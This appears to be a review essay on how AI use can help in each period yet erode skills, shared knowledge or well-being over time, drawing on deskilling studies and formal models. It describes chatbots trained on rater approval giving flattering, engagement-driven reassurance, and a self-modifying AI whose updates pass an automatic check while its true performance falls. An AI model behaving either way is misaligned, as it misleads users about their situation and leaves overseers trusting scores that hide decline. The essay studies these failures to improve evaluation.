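# Detecting slow divergence from long-run goals in AI-mediated systems

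## What trajectory drift is and why one-period tests miss it

Trajectory drift is a slow movement of people or institutions away from their long-run goals while each period, judged alone, looks like an improvement. It matters for AI because many people now use AI systems daily for work, study, advice and company, but most tests of those systems cover a single exchange, a single session or a few weeks. A system can do well on all these tests and still leave its users worse off after a year or two than they would have been without it. How often this happens is an open question.

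At the five sites of a North American hospital system, staff who plan radiation treatment for cancer patients began using an AI system that drafts the dose plan for them to review and adjust. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) studied its first twelve months in routine use. Planning became 15% faster, the plans got slightly better and staff reported more confidence. An administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" Meanwhile, some dosimetrists, the specialists who work out how the dose should fall on the tumour, were doing less by hand or losing skill at it. One who normally built three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's draft. By the ninth month, at least three said they were slower and less proficient at manual planning than a year before. When the researchers asked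 a couple of them to make a plan from scratch, it took them longer than it used to.

The evidence for the decline is weaker than the evidence for the speed-up. It comes from interviews, workshops and observation with 42 professionals, the unaided exercise was informal, and there was no comparison hospital. Colonoscopy studies provide firmer numbers, but their results conflict. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of unaided procedures in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. Seasonal change or a different mix of patients could explain some of that drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after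 AI use and found no significant loss after the AI was removed. The statistical ranges around the two results overlap, so the Norwegian trial weakens the Polish finding but doesn't overturn it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence for deskilling (losing an ability through lack of practice) as one contested observational study, a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings. The hospital case is still useful here because of its structure, however common such cases are.

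### States, paths and horizons

The dosimetrists' manual skill is a state variable, which means that people carry it from one period to the next and that present AI use changes it. Attachment to a chatbot and a community's shared knowledge are also state variables. A model may need several of them. For example, Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, track both a person's skill and the person's tendency to delegate work to AI.

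Write $s_t$ for the state in period $t$ and $a_t$ for the amount of AI use, with $a_t = 0$ meaning none. Welfare in the period is $w(s_t, a_t)$, where $w$ stands for whatever the person or institution cares about in the long run (people dispute which goals belong in it). The next state depends on the present one and on present use:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

A single-period evaluation compares outcomes with and without the AI within one session or one short window. Both sides of the comparison start from the same state:

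$$w(s_t, a_t) - w(s_t, 0)$$

The trajectory effect needs a second path. The counterfactual path is the course that events would have taken without the AI system, or with a different one. Call the states along it $s^*_t$. They begin at the same place, $s^*_0 = s_0$, and then follow $s^*_{t+1} = f(s^*_t, 0)$. The horizon $T$ is the length of time over which the evaluator counts outcomes. The trajectory effect is then

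$$D_T = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \left[ w(s_t, a_t) - w(s^*_t, 0) \right]$$

Adding and subtracting $w(s_t, 0)$ splits each term in two:

$$w(s_t, a_t) - w(s^*_t, 0) = \left[ w(s_t, a_t) - w(s_t, 0) \right] + \left[ w(s_t, 0) - w(s^*_t, 0) \right]$$

The left-hand bracket is the single-period result. The right-hand bracket is the change in the person: how well they would do today without the AI, minus how well they would do today had they never used it. This change starts at zero. In trajectory drift, the single-period result stays positive in every period, but the change in the person grows more negative until it outweighs the gain. For example, a worker might produce 15 more units a day with the tool than without it, while their unaided output has fallen 20 units below what it would have been had they never used the tool. They are then 5 units a day behind, but switching the tool off for a day would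 still show a benefit of 15.

A trajectory-level harm is one that appears only when one compares the whole sequence of interactions with the sequence that would otherwise have happened. Whether it exists can depend on the time horizon, since the same path may be a gain over one year and a loss over ten.

Deskilling can make single-period results look better over time. If the AI's draft is about equally good whoever reviews it, a planner who has become slower at working by hand will show a larger time saving from the tool than she did on the first day. Using the AI can also improve a person's skills, in which case a short test understates the benefit. Pedersen and colleagues had hypothesized that endoscopists would learn from the AI and keep detecting more polyps after losing it.

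### Four reasons for a miss

A test that lasts one session holds the state fixed, because random assignment gives both groups the same average skill at the outset and the session ends before that skill can change. Repeating the test may not help. Suppose the hospital had switched the AI off for a random set of cases every quarter and compared planning times. The same dosimetrists, with the same diminished skill, would have handled both sets, and each quarter's result could have favoured the AI. The hospital would have needed one group of planners to work without the AI for months while their colleagues used it, so that the two groups' skills could diverge. A longer test solves this problem only if people stay in the group to which they were randomly assigned.

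Even with lasting assignment, a test can end too early. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, who say that platform experiments typically last between three days and three months. In the hospital, the first few months produced a vague unease, and complaints about lost speed became concrete only from about the sixth month. A longer test would fix this, but it is expensive, and the AI system may change before the results arrive. Researchers therefore look for surrogates, early measurements that can stand in for late outcomes. A longer test may also add little. Most of the platform experts thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, and that published work exaggerates reversals because they make better stories. However, their experience is mainly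 with outcomes such as activity and revenue, which platforms log every day.

Skill is seldom measured. The hospital had figures for planning time, plan quality and confidence, but none for how well its staff could plan alone, and extending the record of planning times from ten days to ten years would not fill that gap. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a worker whose skill erodes with AI use, and conclude that long-run consequences "cannot be inferred from short-run experiments". *The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the reasoning to whole organisations. Output rises at first in every deployment that a manager would choose, including the ones that end badly, so output figures cannot separate good deployments from bad ones. The manager sees savings while the unmeasured loss of skill grows. More time helps only if that loss eventually affects something that is recorded,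 for instance when the system goes down for a week. The direct remedy is to take the tool away at intervals and measure what people can do without it, as the third phase of the Norwegian trial did.

Asking people how they are doing is a weaker remedy. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that some failures weaken the people and institutions that would have noticed them. A planner who has become worse at judging plans is less able to recognize and report the decline. Some of the hospital staff did notice, which is how the study came to record it, but self-reported confidence had still risen in the early months.

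The remaining reason is that an experiment measures the difference between two groups, so it misses anything that affects both equally. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, give an example that they present as speculation by other researchers. General knowledge grows partly as a by-product of people learning things the slow way. If AI answers replace that effort, people may contribute less to the resources that everyone consults. People randomly assigned to work without AI would still be using the same diminished resources. In the notation, both groups share part of $s$, so the control group no longer follows the counterfactual path.

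Running such an experiment for longer does not solve this problem, because both groups decline along with the shared resource and the measured difference between them can stay at zero indefinitely. Assigning whole hospitals, schools or towns to one condition or the other helps when each unit has its own separate resource, such as a hospital team's ability to catch its own errors. It does not help with the public web, because changes to the web affect every town and leave no unaffected group for comparison.

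### The short horizon in training and testing

Conversational AI systems learn much of their manner from similarly short-term judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare candidate responses and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes similar responses more likely. Because raters judge the response itself, their labels cannot reflect how it affects the user's state over the following months.

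*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, a position paper by Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. On any given evening, a comforting reply such as "they are probably just busy" is not wrong, and a rater may well prefer it. Repeated over weeks, such replies can delay an honest look at the situation, but ratings of individual replies don't capture that delay. Feedback about an outcome becomes sparser and noisier the longer the outcome takes to appear, so training follows more plentiful signals, which in practice are approval and engagement. Commercial incentives push the same way, since usage-based pricing and retention targets reward further conversation even when less would serve the user better.

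Anderson and colleagues find that one-shot preference tests reveal a good deal about the perceived quality of a reply but little about regret, entrenched beliefs or gradual over-reliance, which they count among "trajectory-level harms". *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) also describes the static, single-turn format as dominant among existing benchmarks. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) treats single-turn, multi-turn and long-term emotional harms as different in kind, partly because the timescale affects whether the person harmed can perceive the harm. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) calls on language researchers to move from scoring texts to measuring changes in behaviour.

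Denton and colleagues call the narrow focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia" and group its possible harms into four areas: cognitive capacity, social health, emotional well-being, and identity and agency. In each area, they pair a real near-term benefit with a long-term risk. For example, a companion chatbot can relieve loneliness now but later lower a person's tolerance for the friction of human company. In their view, training a model on written principles, as in Constitutional AI, does not remove the problem because such methods still generally evaluate outputs in isolation.

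A useful warning comes from recommender systems, the software that picks what a feed shows next. Platforms learned that clicks were a poor guide to long-term value and began to optimise for retention over months. The longer horizon did not help because retention was still the wrong target. It measures the platform's success, and Denton and colleagues argue that pursuing it can worsen problems such as addiction.

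Neither paper reports new measurements. Anderson and colleagues argue a position, and Denton and colleagues review existing literature. The latter add that alignment methods are not the only cause of the risks they list and that late outcomes are hard to trace to particular model behaviours. The two papers' description of the training signal follows from how RLHF works and needs little further evidence. The claim that optimising that signal does lasting damage has to be tested empirically, and the citations supporting it are less independent than their number suggests. For example, Denton and colleagues cite the hospital study by Ehsan and colleagues on the erosion of professional expertise. They also cite Caosun and Aral, who cite the same study for the same point.

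A short horizon also does no harm when using the system leaves the state unchanged or improves it, but people disagree about which uses those are. Anderson and colleagues accept immediate preference as a reasonable target for summarising, coding, retrieval and many other productivity tasks, and limit their concern to emotional support and life advice. But planning radiation treatment is a productivity task, and if the deskilling reports hold up, they have drawn the boundary in the wrong place. Their remedy, an opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being, would need follow-up with users days or weeks later. They answer the objection that such data would be noisy and intrusive by saying that developers already optimise for unaudited proxies such as engagement. That is a fair criticism of current practice, but it does not show that noisy, delayed data would work better.

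### Ageing models and fading novelty

Engineers use "drift" for a different problem, in which a model loses accuracy because the world has changed since its training data was collected. The tool gets worse, though the user may stay the same, and an up-to-date benchmark will reveal the decline. In trajectory drift, the tool may be improving. Huang and Vishnoi find, in their model, that a more capable AI can widen the range of starting points from which people end up with low skill. Kasneci and Kasneci group ageing data with persistent memory and long conversations under "temporal integrity", which makes sense as a checklist for a deployed system but mixes changes in the software with changes in its users.

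A novelty effect is easier to mistake for drift, because it also looks like a shrinking benefit. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, define it as a desire to use new technology that tends to diminish over time. Their example is a test on the Microsoft News homepage, which replaced a button for Outlook.com with one for the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the difference fell rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe that many people had clicked expecting Outlook.com, and they stopped the test early. The extra clicks were mostly due to confusion, so users lost no real benefit when the clicks declined. A more ordinary case in Sigerson and colleagues' collection is a notification badge at Pinterest, which raised daily active users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later.

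A benefit that is simply fading and one that will turn into harm can look the same as they decline, so a short test that covers only the decline cannot tell them apart. Removing the feature gives a better clue. Former users should do about as well as people who never had it if only the novelty has worn off, but they will do worse if they have lost a skill.

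## Formal models in which every step helps and the path is worse

Even if using an AI tool erodes some of people's skill, the tool may still be worth having, depending on how much it adds each day, how quickly the skill fades and how far ahead the person in charge looks. A formal model makes these quantities explicit. It also includes the counterfactual path, what would have happened under the other choice, which no hospital or firm can observe for itself, so anyone can compare the two paths exactly.

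### The augmentation trap

Caosun and Aral describe a single worker whose skill $S$ is also the amount she produces without AI. Someone, perhaps the worker and perhaps her manager, sets the intensity of AI use $u$ between 0 and 1. Output is then

$$(1-u)S + (\alpha + \beta S - \gamma u)\,u$$

The part $(1-u)S$ is the work she still does herself. The tool adds $\alpha$ whoever uses it, and $\beta S$ that depends on her judgement. The term $\gamma$ makes each further bit of delegation pay less, because people hand over the easiest tasks first. Skill grows with practice and fades with delegation:

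$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \kappa\bar{S}(1-u) - \kappa S$$

Here $\bar{S}$ is the most skill she could reach, and $\kappa$ is the rate of both learning and forgetting. Constant use at $u = 0.5$ would leave her skill at $\bar{S}/2$.

In this example, $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 1$, $\kappa = 0.3$, $\bar{S} = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$. The terms in which $u$ multiplies $S$ cancel, so output is $S + u - u^2$. The worker starts at full skill and would produce 1 forever without AI. The decision-maker has a discount rate of $\delta = 0.1$, so output a year from now counts for about 10% less than output today. The choice of rate is partly a value judgement.

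A decision-maker who knows all this can work out the best level of use. An extra unit of skill adds 1 to output straight away, but it fades at rate $\kappa$ and its later benefits count for less at rate $\delta$, so its total worth is $1/(\delta+\kappa) = 2.5$. Each unit of $u$ slows the growth of skill by $\kappa\bar{S} = 0.3$, which costs $0.3 \times 2.5 = 0.75$. The immediate benefit of slightly more AI is $1 - 2u$. The two balance when

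$$1 - 2u = 0.75, \quad \text{so} \quad u = 0.125$$

The gain on any given day is $0.125 - 0.125^2 = 0.109$, and output jumps from 1 to 1.109 on adoption. Skill then slides towards $1 - u = 0.875$:

$$S(t) = 0.875 + 0.125\,e^{-0.3t}$$

Adding the daily gain gives output of $0.984 + 0.125\,e^{-0.3t}$. Output falls back to 1 when $e^{-0.3t} = 1/8$, at $t = \ln 8 / 0.3 \approx 6.9$, where Caosun and Aral measure $t$ in years.

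| Years since adoption | Skill (output if the AI is off that day) | Output with AI | Same-day gain | Output had AI never arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.109 | 0.109 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.926 | 1.035 | 0.109 | 1 |
| 6.9 | 0.891 | 1.000 | 0.109 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.876 | 0.986 | 0.109 | 1 |
| Long run | 0.875 | 0.984 | 0.109 | 1 |

The same-day gain never shrinks, but the change in the worker falls from zero to −0.125, and after 6.9 years this loss outweighs the gain. Her total output since adoption stays ahead of the path without AI until about year 27, because the later losses take that long to cancel the early surplus. With discounting at 10% a year, the total never falls behind. The AI path is worth 10.16 and the path without AI is worth 10, so somebody who foresaw the whole decline would still adopt the tool.

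Whether this happens depends on $\alpha$, how useful the tool is by itself. Below 0.75, the decision-maker does not adopt the tool. Between 0.75 and 1.25, she adopts it and long-run output ends up below 1. Above 1.25, the tool helps both on the first day and in the long run. Above 2.75, the best policy is to hand all the work to the tool, and although the worker's skill then decays to nothing, output still settles at 1.75 or more. In general, the harmful range runs from $\kappa\bar{S}/(\delta+\kappa)$ to $(2\delta+\kappa)\bar{S}/(\delta+\kappa)$, so it widens with impatience and shrinks to zero as $\delta$ approaches zero.

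The loss is also small. Within the harmful range, it is largest at $\alpha = 1$, where a decision-maker with a 10% discount rate loses 1.6% of long-run output under these settings. Caosun and Aral call this a steady-state loss and reserve the term "augmentation trap" for a worse outcome, in which the worker's whole path, valued at her own discount rate, is worth less than never having had AI. A worker who sets her own level of use cannot fall into this trap, because she could have chosen not to use AI at all.

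A manager can put the worker in this trap. Suppose the manager expects to stay three years and so discounts at 0.33, while the worker still discounts at 0.1. The same calculation now gives $u = 0.26$. The daily gain rises to 0.193, long-run output drops to 0.931, and the worker's path is worth slightly less to her than a career without AI. The manager's policy would still look better than the worker's in a comparison over a single day. The trap can also arise when manager and worker are equally patient, if the firm ignores part of the skill's value to her, such as the ability to change employers.

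When $\beta = 1$, everyone gains equally from the tool. When $\beta$ is lower, weaker workers gain most, use it most and lose skill fastest, which makes them rely on it more. In one of Caosun and Aral's illustrations, workers who start below a third of their potential see their skill decline to zero, while those who start above it reach full skill. A team-wide average could look stable while this happened.

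The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI use always slows the growth of skill, which excludes tools that teach and new skills that replace old ones. Caosun and Aral also hold $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed. AI tools have been improving quickly, so a deployment might move out of the harmful range before the seventh year. It might also move in the other direction, because users who come to trust a tool stop checking its work, so their judgement adds less.

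### When the thing that erodes belongs to everyone

A farsighted worker can protect her own skill but can do little about a stock of knowledge that thousands of other people maintain. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a society in which good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case at hand, such as one patient's symptoms. The same effort to learn produces both. A doctor who works out a difficult diagnosis helps her patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. She benefits from helping her patient, but the added medical knowledge benefits later doctors, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work.

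The AI in the model gives advice about the case at hand. Write $X$ for the precision of general knowledge (one divided by the variance of the community's best estimate) and $\tau$ for the precision of the AI's advice. A person gains more from effort when $X$ is high, because details about a case are more useful to somebody who understands the general picture. She gains less when $\tau$ is high, because the AI has already told her most of what she would have found out. General knowledge passes from one cohort to the next by the rule

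$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda E_t} + \Sigma^2$$

where $E_t$ is the cohort's total effort, $\lambda$ is the general knowledge that each unit of effort yields, and $\Sigma^2$ measures how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge stale.

For a given level of general knowledge $X$, better advice can only help the people alive today, since they could ignore it and work as before. But they work less, so the next cohort inherits a smaller $X$. Both the good advice and the smaller $X$ then lead that cohort to work less.

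Long-run welfare therefore rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point, then falls. Once advice is good, extra accuracy adds less and less, while each loss of general knowledge lowers welfare more as the stock shrinks. In the limit of perfect advice, welfare falls to the level it would have if nobody knew anything. This extreme result comes from assuming that knowledge of a particular case is worthless to someone with no general knowledge.

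Whether the decline is gradual or sudden depends on the elasticity of effort $\varepsilon$, the percentage by which people cut their effort when its return falls by 1%. The critical value is 4. When the stock of general knowledge $X$ is near zero, staleness removes an amount proportional to $X^2$ each period, while people choose effort proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$. If $\varepsilon$ is above 4, effort shrinks faster than the amount needed for upkeep, and a small stock drains away completely. A larger stock can still sustain itself, so there are two stable levels, zero and a higher one, with a threshold between them. More accurate AI raises the threshold and lowers the upper stable level. At a critical accuracy the two meet, and beyond it general knowledge collapses from any starting point.

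The best level of accuracy is below this tipping point, but not far below. Acemoglu and colleagues show that as the community sharing knowledge becomes very large, the ratio of the best accuracy to the critical one approaches $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity. This limit is more than 0.8 whenever a tipping point exists. A regulator who let accuracy rise until long-run welfare stopped improving would already be most of the way to the tipping point. As a remedy, Acemoglu and colleagues propose deliberately blurring the AI's advice.

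In a reply essay, *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each cohort in the model consists of identical people who live for one period and make the same choice. Real generations overlap, and older experts teach, edit and keep up standards for reasons that don't change when novices get good advice. In the equation, their work adds a steady inflow $k$ to $\lambda E_t$. Even if everybody else stopped learning, the next period's stock of knowledge would be $1/(1/k + \Sigma^2)$, which is more than zero, so knowledge could never vanish.

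The algebra is right, and Acemoglu and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they let machine-generated data supply the inflow. The inflow rules out a fall to zero, but a steep fall remains possible. If $k$ is small, the lower steady state rises only slightly, and sufficiently accurate AI can still eliminate the upper one. The inflow also has to come from somebody. Today's older experts acquired their judgement by doing work that AI may now take over, so if a generation of novices learns little, there would eventually be few experts to succeed them. Overlapping generations might then delay the decline by decades and make it harder to notice.

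Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that individuals undervalue their contribution to shared knowledge, but dispute that this leads to collapse. Their strongest objection is to the baseline assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, has already given biologists a large body of such knowledge. If AI contributes enough, or makes it easier for people to write up what they learn, shared knowledge can grow as AI becomes more accurate.

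They also stress that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. An elasticity of 4 is high, and licensing, liability and reputation keep doctors, lawyers and engineers learning even when a machine answers well. Measuring it will take care, because there are two elasticities and an estimate of one would not determine the other. Kallel and El Louadi define elasticity as the response of effort to the AI's accuracy, but the threshold of 4 applies to the response of effort to the return on effort.

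Their remaining objections carry less weight or concern policy. They argue that the model cannot represent new kinds of expertise, that no company would voluntarily blur its own product, and that people raised similar alarms about writing and printing. They concede that those earlier tools stored or spread the results of reasoning, while AI can do the reasoning. They suggest watching whether AI recommendations get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. That would be a good test of a wider version of the theory, but not of the baseline model, in which the AI's accuracy is fixed and the loss comes from people's declining ability to use its advice.

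Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, let the AI itself wear out. Developers train new models partly on the output of old ones, which can make them less accurate and less varied. In the model, people work in pairs on a joint product, and those who see others doing better copy them. Using the paper's illustrative figures, work by hand costs a person 2 and work with AI costs 1.5. If both partners work by hand, each receives a benefit of 4.5 and keeps 2.5 after costs. The first person to switch to AI keeps 3. As the share of people using AI, $x$, goes up, its quality goes down, and average welfare is

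$$2.5 + 0.5x - 2x^2$$

Average welfare rises to 2.53 when an eighth of the population uses AI, then falls back to 2.5 when a quarter does. People keep switching until half of them use AI, because until then each person who switches still gains personally. By that point, average welfare has fallen to 2.25.

Baumann and colleagues prove that welfare always ends up lower if people would have done the task without AI and some still do it by hand afterwards. For tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, such as routine transcription, AI raises welfare even though its quality declines. The proof assumes that AI work is never better than human work, but AlphaFold is a counterexample here too.

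### Always taking the largest gain

In the models so far, someone's private incentive differs from the common good or something important goes unmeasured, but helpful steps can lead to a worse path without either condition. *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025) studies a planner who wants only to raise average welfare and can see everyone's welfare at all times. At each step she can help a fixed number of people, whose welfare rises while everyone else's falls. Better-off people gain more from help and lose less without it.

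In a small example, a planner can help one of two people at each step. The better-off person gains 5 with help and loses 1 without it, while the worse-off person gains 3 with help and loses 2 without it. Helping the better-off person changes total welfare by $5 - 2 = 3$, and helping the worse-off person changes it by $3 - 1 = 2$. A planner who takes the largest immediate gain therefore helps the better-off person at every step, raising total welfare by 3 each time.

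A planner who always helps whoever is worse off starts with a gain of 2. Eventually both people reach the level where a person gains 5 when helped and loses only 1 when not. Total welfare then grows by 4 per step, and the policy that looked worse permanently overtakes the other.

This reversal requires what the paper calls a survival condition, meaning that the budget is large enough to keep everyone from declining even when gains are smallest and losses largest. The example meets this condition because $3 > 2$. Under the opposite "ruin" condition, no policy can keep everyone from declining. Spreading help then lets the whole population fall to the level where help achieves least, while concentrating it keeps a few people rising, so choosing the largest immediate gain is also better in the long run.

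Wu and colleagues also simulated 206 individuals with starting incomes from a US Census Bureau survey. Policies that sought the largest gain did better for the first few hundred of 6,000 steps and worse after that. Choosing people at random eventually did as well as helping the neediest but took longer, which suggests that the damage comes from abandoning people altogether. The result depends on worse-off people losing more. The policies did equally well in simulations where everyone lost the same amount, and the largest-gain policies did better where better-off people lost more.

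Although the paper is about welfare programmes, its reasoning applies to any system that picks the best immediate result at each step. It also suggests using short pilots to estimate how gains and losses vary with a person's starting level, since those estimates indicate whether the survival condition holds. A pilot that reports only which policy did better over a few months will favour the wrong one.

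### Updates that all pass the test

A test can also approve every change to a piece of software while the software gets worse overall. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI system that proposes changes to itself, with an automatic check that accepts a change only if the new version scores higher than the old. The check limits the time for each task so that it is sure to finish.

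The construction starts with 100 tasks and a program that solves all of them, but slightly too slowly for the time limit. The program therefore scores 0 on the check, although its true score is 100. The first update makes it solve one task within the limit and fail another, so its score on the check rises to 1 and its true score falls to 99. Each later update does the same with two more tasks. After 50 updates, the score on the check has risen 50 times in a row, and the true score has fallen to 50.

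The check works as its designers specified, and no part of the program is designed to deceive. Comparing the last version with the first under the same time limit would not reveal the loss either, because the last version wins by 50 to 0. A single run with a longer limit would reveal it at any stage. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend a tight limit for routine checks and an occasional evaluation with a longer one.

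The case is artificial, since few developers would start from a program that scores zero, but it proves that such a sequence can exist. It also exposes a common fault, which is that a check with a fixed budget assigns no value to anything that takes longer than the budget allows. In a test of people who use AI, the corresponding budget is the length of the study.

### Finding out too late

In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who notices the decline can stop using AI and regain half of the lost skill in 2.3 years. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, asks whether people would stop. In this model, working without AI gives a person a benefit equal to their skill, which ranges from 0 to 1, while working with AI gives a fixed benefit $b$ regardless of skill. People compare themselves with a random colleague and tend to copy that colleague's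 choice about using AI if it brings a higher benefit. Practice moves skill towards 1, and reliance on AI moves it towards 0.

Among experts who all earn 1, AI spreads only if $b$ is above 1. But once everyone relies on AI, a person who gives it up starts with almost no skill and earns almost nothing. She may well return to AI before her skill recovers, and until it does, few colleagues will copy her. Independent work spreads again only if people who give up AI have an average skill above $b$ during the time they work without it. With Lambiotte's standard settings, this requires $b$ to be below 0.32. If $b$ is between 0.32 and 1, a population of experts stays expert and a population of AI users stays dependent, even though its members earn less than experts would.

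Lambiotte then lets people occasionally switch at random, which narrows this range to between 0.48 and 0.82, and simulates a temporary advantage. The benefit $b$ starts at 0.6, with experts largely ignoring AI, rises to 1.2 for a while, perhaps because of low prices, and returns to 0.6. When the rise lasted 15 time units, all 20 simulated populations went back to working mostly without AI. When it lasted 16, 30% stayed with AI, and when it lasted 17, all did. If people reconsider their habits about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months.

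During those months AI work earned 1.2 and the best expert earned 1, so every comparison correctly favoured AI. The harm appeared only when the advantage ended and people earned 0.6 for work that had once earned them 1. An evaluator who measured unaided skill in the first three months would have seen it falling while a return was still easy, whereas waiting for earnings to drop would have revealed the problem only after the population could no longer return on its own.

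The speed of relearning determines how good AI can be before a population can no longer go back, and doubling that speed raises the limit from 0.32 to 0.49. Faster forgetting doesn't change the limit, but it shortens the time available. A temporary advantage had to last about 37 time units to trap a population when skills faded slowly, but only 11 when they faded 16 times faster. Retraining therefore makes return possible in more cases, while a tool that keeps its users mentally engaged gives people longer to notice the problem.

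Populations with the same averages can move in opposite directions. Lambiotte started several model populations with 70% of people using AI and a mean skill of 0.6. Some ended with everyone using AI and others with nobody using it, depending on who had the skill. A unit of skill among non-users contributed about three times as much to a return to working without AI as a unit among AI users, because colleagues can see what non-users earn with their skill, while AI users' skill keeps fading unseen.

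The November 2026 model uses no real data, and it assumes that people copy one another without looking ahead. Skill in the model always recovers with practice, so an employer or a profession could escape Lambiotte's trap by having everyone return to practising at the same time and continue until they had relearned the skill. The trap is a failure of coordination, and how severe it is in practice depends on how much workplaces leave the decision to individuals.

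Coordination would not be enough in the model in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026). Its state variable is the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems by diagnosing them, trying alternatives and changing course. Battu assumes that rebuilding this ability takes mentors, routines and experience, so it recovers more slowly the less of it remains. Below a certain level, it keeps shrinking even after people stop using AI, and only deliberate retraining can restore it.

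With Battu's illustrative numbers, the ability fails to recover after AI use stops completely only if less than about 5% of its maximum is left. The effect disappears if a weak ability is no harder to rebuild than a strong one, and it reverses if the AI encourages exploration, for instance by offering competing explanations for the user to judge. Battu's point about testing is more useful. This ability shows in results only when circumstances change, so a test that gives people a familiar task without the AI could miss its loss entirely.

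### From equations to measurements

These models provide several consistent examples of paths that are not improvements overall even though every step is, and one example is enough to prove that this is possible. They also turn a vague worry into conditions that can be checked, such as whether people who become worse off then decline faster, or whether skills return more slowly than habits change.

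Checking these models requires more than one overall measure of unaided skill. An employer would need to measure heavy and infrequent AI users separately, and to track how quickly heavy users improve once they resume practice. A professional body could track how much its members still publish or explain to one another as AI advice gets better. Tests would have to include some unfamiliar problems and, for software, an occasional run with a much larger budget.

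These models can't be used to estimate how often real deployments go wrong, because their decisive numbers are assumptions. Even Wu and colleagues, who took starting incomes from a survey, made up the gains and losses. The range from 0.75 to 1.25 in the worked example is not a share of jobs. Caosun and Aral suggest that AI leaves workers worse off in entry-level financial analysis and helps experienced doctors who use diagnostic AI, but they did not measure the effect in either case.

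Agreement between the models also adds little evidence, because most of them assume that AI displaces practice or learning that people would otherwise have done. The reversal weakens or disappears in versions that relax this assumption. Experiments are needed to measure how far the assumption holds for real users.

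## Randomised studies of people who use AI

Researchers can test whether a particular AI tool displaces practice by choosing at random who gets it, letting everybody work or study for a while, and then testing both groups without it. This final test measures the change in the person. A similar approach works for attachment and well-being, which researchers can measure repeatedly while people talk to a chatbot.

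### Practising with the answer to hand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. The pupils took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, each made up of a teacher's review of a topic, practice problems and a closed-book exam. Only the practice differed between classes. Some classes used GPT Base, a plain chat window to the GPT-4 model. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran the same model with a hidden prompt containing the correct solution and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The remaining classes used their notes and textbooks. Nobody had AI in the exam, where each problem closely resembled one from the practice period.

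*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the study's working paper, reports that in practice, pupils without AI earned about 28% of the marks, those with GPT Base 42% and those with GPT Tutor 65%. In the exam, pupils who had practised without AI or with GPT Tutor earned 32%, and those who had used GPT Base earned 27%. Compared with practising without AI, using GPT Base, the plain chatbot, raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor, which gave hints, raised practice scores much more but made no detectable difference to exam scores.

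A pupil who could keep GPT Base for ever would still do better than one who never had it, because the 14-point gain in practice is larger than the 5-point loss in the exam. Each of the four exams tested only that day's topic, so the study can't show how pupils' mathematics would change over a year, or whether the loss would grow enough to outweigh the gain.

GPT Base could have harmed pupils' learning either by misleading them or by doing their thinking for them. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers asked it that repeatedly, it was right only 51% of the time. But the harm to exam scores was about the same whether or not GPT Base had often reasoned wrongly about the practice version of a problem, though its arithmetic errors may have lowered scores slightly. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils mainly used the chatbot as a crutch. If so,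 a more accurate model would not have solved the problem, and pupils might have relied on it even more.

Pupils with GPT Base did not realise that they had learned less than their peers, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought that they had done significantly better in the exam.

Adults learning on the job had a similar result, though AI helped them less in the short run. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who wrote Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, and half could use a GPT-4o assistant that was able to write the whole solution. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, but all 26 people who had it finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The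 AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because people working alone had run into more errors and learned from fixing them.

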